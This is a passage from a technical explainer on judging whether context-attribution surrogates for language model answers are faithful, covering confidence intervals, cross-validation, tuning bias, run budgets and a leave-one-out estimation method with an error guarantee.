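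Even with the right model, deleting sentences can't show where an answer came from if it depends on what the passage leaves out. Chlenski and colleagues note that "false" answers in BoolQ often depend on such omissions. Suppose a model outputs that a museum has no café because none of the ten sentences about the museum mentions one. Deleting any number of them still leaves no mention of a café, so the answer may stay the same under every mask. A surrogate with ten zero weights would then predict every ablation correctly, although the model had to process all ten sentences to reach its answer.

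## Can the check be run on a single response, and at what cost?

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a user hold out a few ablations, compute a score such as the LDS on them, and decide whether to trust the attribution. Their benchmark can't show whether the attribution for a single response is faithful, because it averages over up to 1,000 examples. An average LDS of 0.8 could come from 900 responses at 0.87 and 100 at 0.17, and a user wouldn't know which group their response was in.

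A benchmark can also be precise with few masks per response, because the errors largely cancel when averaged over 1,000 responses, but a check on a single response doesn't benefit from that averaging.

### How precise is a score from a few masks?

A standard approximation by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives an interval for a correlation r measured on m held-out masks. It converts r to a scale on which the sampling error is nearly normal:

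$$z=\tfrac12\log\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of } z\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{m-3}}$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval. The table shows the result for an observed correlation of 0.8.

| Held-out masks | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 |

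With only five masks, the check is almost useless. With 20, it can rule out a surrogate that predicts nothing, but the surrogate could still explain anywhere from 31% to 84% of the variance after the best rescaling. An RMSE of 0.5 measured on 20 masks has an interval of about 0.38 to 0.72, assuming normally distributed errors.

Fisher's approximation assumes that the masks are independent, that the user fixed the surrogate before seeing the results, and that predicted and actual values roughly follow a joint normal distribution. The last assumption often fails, as in the Antarctica example, where the points fell into four clusters.

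For the LDS, which is a rank correlation, a bootstrap is a better choice. The user randomly draws 20 pairs, with replacement, from the 20 pairs of predicted and actual values and computes the LDS of that sample. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting LDS values are the interval. This takes no further runs of the language model.

A bootstrap can't make up for masks missing from the original sample. In the earlier example with four sentences containing an unusual name, one mask in 16 removes all four. About 28% of sets of 20 masks contain no such mask, and a bootstrap interval computed from one of those sets wouldn't reflect the most extreme ablations.

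### Using every run for both fitting and testing

Refitting a regression takes a fraction of a second, while each new mask requires a run of the language model. Cross-validation takes advantage of this difference. Suppose a user has 52 masks with their results:

1. Split the masks at random into five groups of 10 or 11.
2. Fit the surrogate to four of the groups and predict the results in the remaining group.
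3. Repeat until each group has been left out once.
4. Compare all 52 predictions with the actual results.
5. Fit the final surrogate to all 52 masks.

The prediction for each mask comes from a surrogate fitted without it, and every run is used for both fitting and testing. The score is usually slightly too low, because each test surrogate is fitted to only about 42 masks. By Fisher's formula, a correlation of 0.8 on 52 masks has an interval of 0.67 to 0.88, but the true uncertainty may be larger because the five surrogates share most of their data.

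Correlation can mislead when the folds are small. Suppose the surrogate's weights are all zero and the user leaves out one mask at a time. The surrogate then predicts the average of the other results for each mask, and this average is lowest when the omitted result is highest. The correlation is exactly −1, although the surrogate is merely uninformative. Squared error or R² is safer here because it reflects this much more fairly. With 52 masks, for example, R² is −0.04.

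The refits also show how stable the weights are. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) recommends cross-validation for estimating standard deviations or confidence intervals for local feature contributions. A sentence's score is more credible if its weight is near 1.8 in all five refits than if the weight ranges from 0 to 2.5. The spread still understates the uncertainty, since any two refits share about three-quarters of their masks.

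### How tuning spoils the held-out masks

Suppose a user tries ten LASSO penalties, scores each surrogate on the same 20 held-out masks, and reports the best score. If all ten surrogates have a true correlation of 0.6 and their sampling errors are independent, the reported score will be about 0.79. Surrogates with similar penalties make similar predictions, so the inflation is usually smaller in practice, but the score still tends to be too high.

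Choosing sources this way is riskier because there are more options. Suppose a user decides how many sentences to include by adding whichever one best matches the held-out results. Among 98 sentences with no effect, the one that best matches 20 noisy results will typically have a correlation of about 0.58 with them, positive or negative. Adding it improves the held-out score by chance, and the user has no unused masks left to check the improvement.

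The simplest protection is a fixed penalty, as in ContextCite. A user who wants to tune the penalty can cross-validate within the fitting masks, then score the chosen surrogate once on the held-out masks. Butler and colleagues separated tuning from scoring in this way.

### A budget of 59 runs

Suppose the user fits a surrogate with 32 runs, as in ContextCite's smallest setting. A reasonable check might then take 27 more:

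- Twenty fresh half-removals test the fit under the usual ablation distribution. They catch a surrogate with too few fitting masks or a language model that is far from linear.
- One run without the five top-scored sources tests whether the response needs them. It catches a ranking that missed an alternative source for the answer.
- One run with only those five tests whether they are enough. It catches a ranking that missed something the answer also needs.
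- Five runs, each without one of the five sources, test whether the weights hold near the full context. They catch weights that describe a half-empty context but not a single cut.

The language model has already scored the response with the full context, so comparing that value with the surrogate's prediction takes no extra run.

An invented example shows how the results can disagree. Sentences A and B state the same fact, and the log-odds are −4 when A, B and C are all absent. They rise by 6 if A or B or both are present, and by 2 if C is present. Suppose the surrogate is close to the best linear fit, with weights of 3 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, and an intercept of −2.5. Sentences D and E complete the top five, with weights near zero.

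| Change to the full context | Runs | Predicted fall in log-odds | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the top five | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Keep only the top five | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove A | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Remove B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Remove C | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove D or E | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On half-removals, the correlation is about 0.84, and the removal and retention tests look perfect. The problem shows up only in the single removals, and it matters to an editor who wants to cut A. The surrogate also predicts 5.5 for the full context, where the actual value is 4.

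Other combinations of results suggest different explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation | Useful next run |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the top five and keeping only them both cause large falls | The response also needs sources outside the top five | Keep the top ten |
| Neither causes much of a fall | Other text repeats the answer, or the model already knows it | Remove the whole context |
| Single removals cause larger falls than predicted | The model needs several sources together | Remove combinations of the top five |
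| Half-removals fit badly, but the top five are both needed and enough | The ranking found the right sources, but the weights are unreliable | None, if the user needs only the list |

The fit takes 32 runs, each with about half the text removed, so together they process about as much context as 16 runs on the full text. The check takes only 27 runs, but some of them use longer contexts, so they process about the same amount in total. Adding the check therefore roughly doubles the compute.

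Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that the ablation runs can be done in parallel and reused for every statement in a response. The 20 half-removals can also be reused, but the other seven runs must wait for the fit because they depend on which sources score highest for a given statement. Checking all four sentences of a response therefore takes at most 52 + 4 × 7 = 80 runs instead of 236.

### Is there a published pass mark?

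No published threshold seems to exist for accepting a surrogate on a single response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues leave the decision to the user. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends choosing a metric that matches the purpose of the explanation, reporting the perturbation distribution, and describing where the explanation is valid.

Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task until its R² exceeded 0.9. They did this to get a reliable picture of the interactions before analyzing them, and they don't propose 0.9 as a standard for users.

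A universal threshold may not make much sense, because a user who needs only a ranking can tolerate larger errors than one who reports changes in odds.

The user should set the threshold before looking at the results and compare it with the lower end of the interval. For example, ruling out a correlation below 0.7 requires an observed correlation of at least 0.87 with 20 masks, or 0.79 with 100.

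### What to do when the check fails

If the held-out error is still falling as the number of fitting masks grows, the obvious remedy is to run more ablations. The 20 held-out masks can join the fitting set, but the new surrogate must then be tested on new masks. Repeating this until the surrogate passes makes it more likely to pass by chance. A surrogate with a true correlation of 0.6 has about a 5% chance of scoring 0.8 or more on 20 masks, and about a one-in-five chance of doing so at least once in five attempts.

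If single removals cause much smaller falls than predicted, the user can look for repeated passages and group them. In the example above, removing A and B together takes one run and lowers the log-odds by 6. The user can replace A and B in the regression with one variable that is 1 if at least one of them is present. The log-odds are then exactly linear in the variables, with weights of 6 for the group and 2 for C, and the existing runs are enough to fit the regression. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* similarly suggests adding manually constructed interactions to LIME. Since the user chose the group after seeing the results, the grouping needs a new test.

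Duplicating text can test how a method handles repetition. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) copies some instructions within prompts, to imitate the repetition common in templates and agent software, and measures how sensitive the explanations are to it. A user could copy a top-scored sentence and compare its weight before and after. Ablations that remove half the context should split the credit between identical copies, so a lower weight would not mean that the fact had become less important.

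An interaction model is a more general remedy. Kang and colleagues report that, in a context of 128 sentences, the three-way combination SPEX ranked highest was the three sentences people had marked as relevant. But for the 98-sentence Antarctica article, even the smallest ProxySPEX budget is about 1,300 runs, compared with ContextCite's 32.

Butler and colleagues also warn that ProxySPEX's trees do worse when inputs matter in combination but not on their own. The two instructions that each reverse an answer are an example, because neither has any effect on average. They add that interactions are harder for people to interpret than single scores.

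For a short list of sources, measuring every combination is an option that takes less compute. Five sources have 32 combinations, and the check has already measured seven of them: the full context, the five single removals and the removal of all five. Running the other 25 gives the exact effect of removing any combination of the five while the rest of the context stays in place.

The last option is to give no attribution. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* notes that a poor local fit is informative because it often indicates strong nonlinearity or complex interactions, but calls explanations from such a fit "likely unacceptable". A user can still report direct measurements, such as how far the response probability falls when the top five sentences are removed. The user should also say that the surrogate failed, or readers may take the missing scores to mean that no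 source mattered.

### Single removals with a guarantee

An alternative to checking a surrogate is to estimate the effects of interest by a method with a proven error bound. Liaw and colleagues do this for leave-one-out effects. Their algorithm gives each source a weight between 0 (fully present) and 1 (removed) and treats the log-probability of the response as a smooth function of these weights. It then works in four steps:

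1. Compute the gradient at the full context, which gives the first-order effect of every source exactly.
2. Choose random directions in the space of weights and compute higher-order derivatives along them. Each direction gives a noisy estimate of the remaining effect for all sources at once.
3. Average the estimates after discarding the most extreme ones.
4. Remove the sources whose estimates appear noisiest, one at a time, and measure their effects exactly.

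The proof assumes stability, which means that the higher-order terms of the function shrink quickly. If T⁽ʳ⁾ is the array of all terms of order r in its Taylor expansion, then for every order r ≥ 1 and every B > 0,

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F\le\frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. With high probability, every estimate is then within ε·α(4) of the true value, after a number of calls proportional to

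$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

This number doesn't grow with the length of the context. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm using the same kind of derivative information can improve on it by more than a constant factor. The formula gives 15 for ε = 0.1 and 215 for ε = 0.01, each multiplied by an unstated constant.

They tested the algorithm on Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, with a single prompt containing 12 short passages. Only the seventh passage answered the question, which was about the color a ceramic coating turns when heated. They measured the effect of the seventh passage exactly and estimated the effects of the others from eight random directions, repeating the procedure 128 times.

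The estimated higher-order terms shrank over the four orders examined, which is consistent with stability. The estimates also varied less than those from an earlier kind of sketch with the same number of directions. The paper calls its experiments "extremely minimal" and a proof of concept, and acknowledges that removing all 12 passages one by one might be faster.

The proof also doesn't cover this test. It relies on a result about averages that discard extreme values, and that result requires at least 370 random directions for 95% confidence. If a context has fewer than 370 sources, the algorithm would simply remove each one in turn.

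The guarantee has other limits:

- It covers single removals only, so it gives no bound for half-removals, the top-k drop or retention.
- The error scales with α(4), which a user generally doesn't know. Four orders on one prompt can't establish stability for another.
- Removal means blocking attention, so the estimates may not hold for deleted text.
- Each call computes gradients and higher derivatives. This takes more work than an ordinary run and requires access to the model's internals.

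For short contexts, measuring every leave-one-out effect directly is a strong option. An average HotpotQA context has 42 sentences, so 42 ordinary runs give all the single-removal effects exactly, without a surrogate or a stability assumption. This takes 17 fewer runs than fitting and checking a surrogate on the budget above, but it doesn't show what happens when several sentences are removed together.
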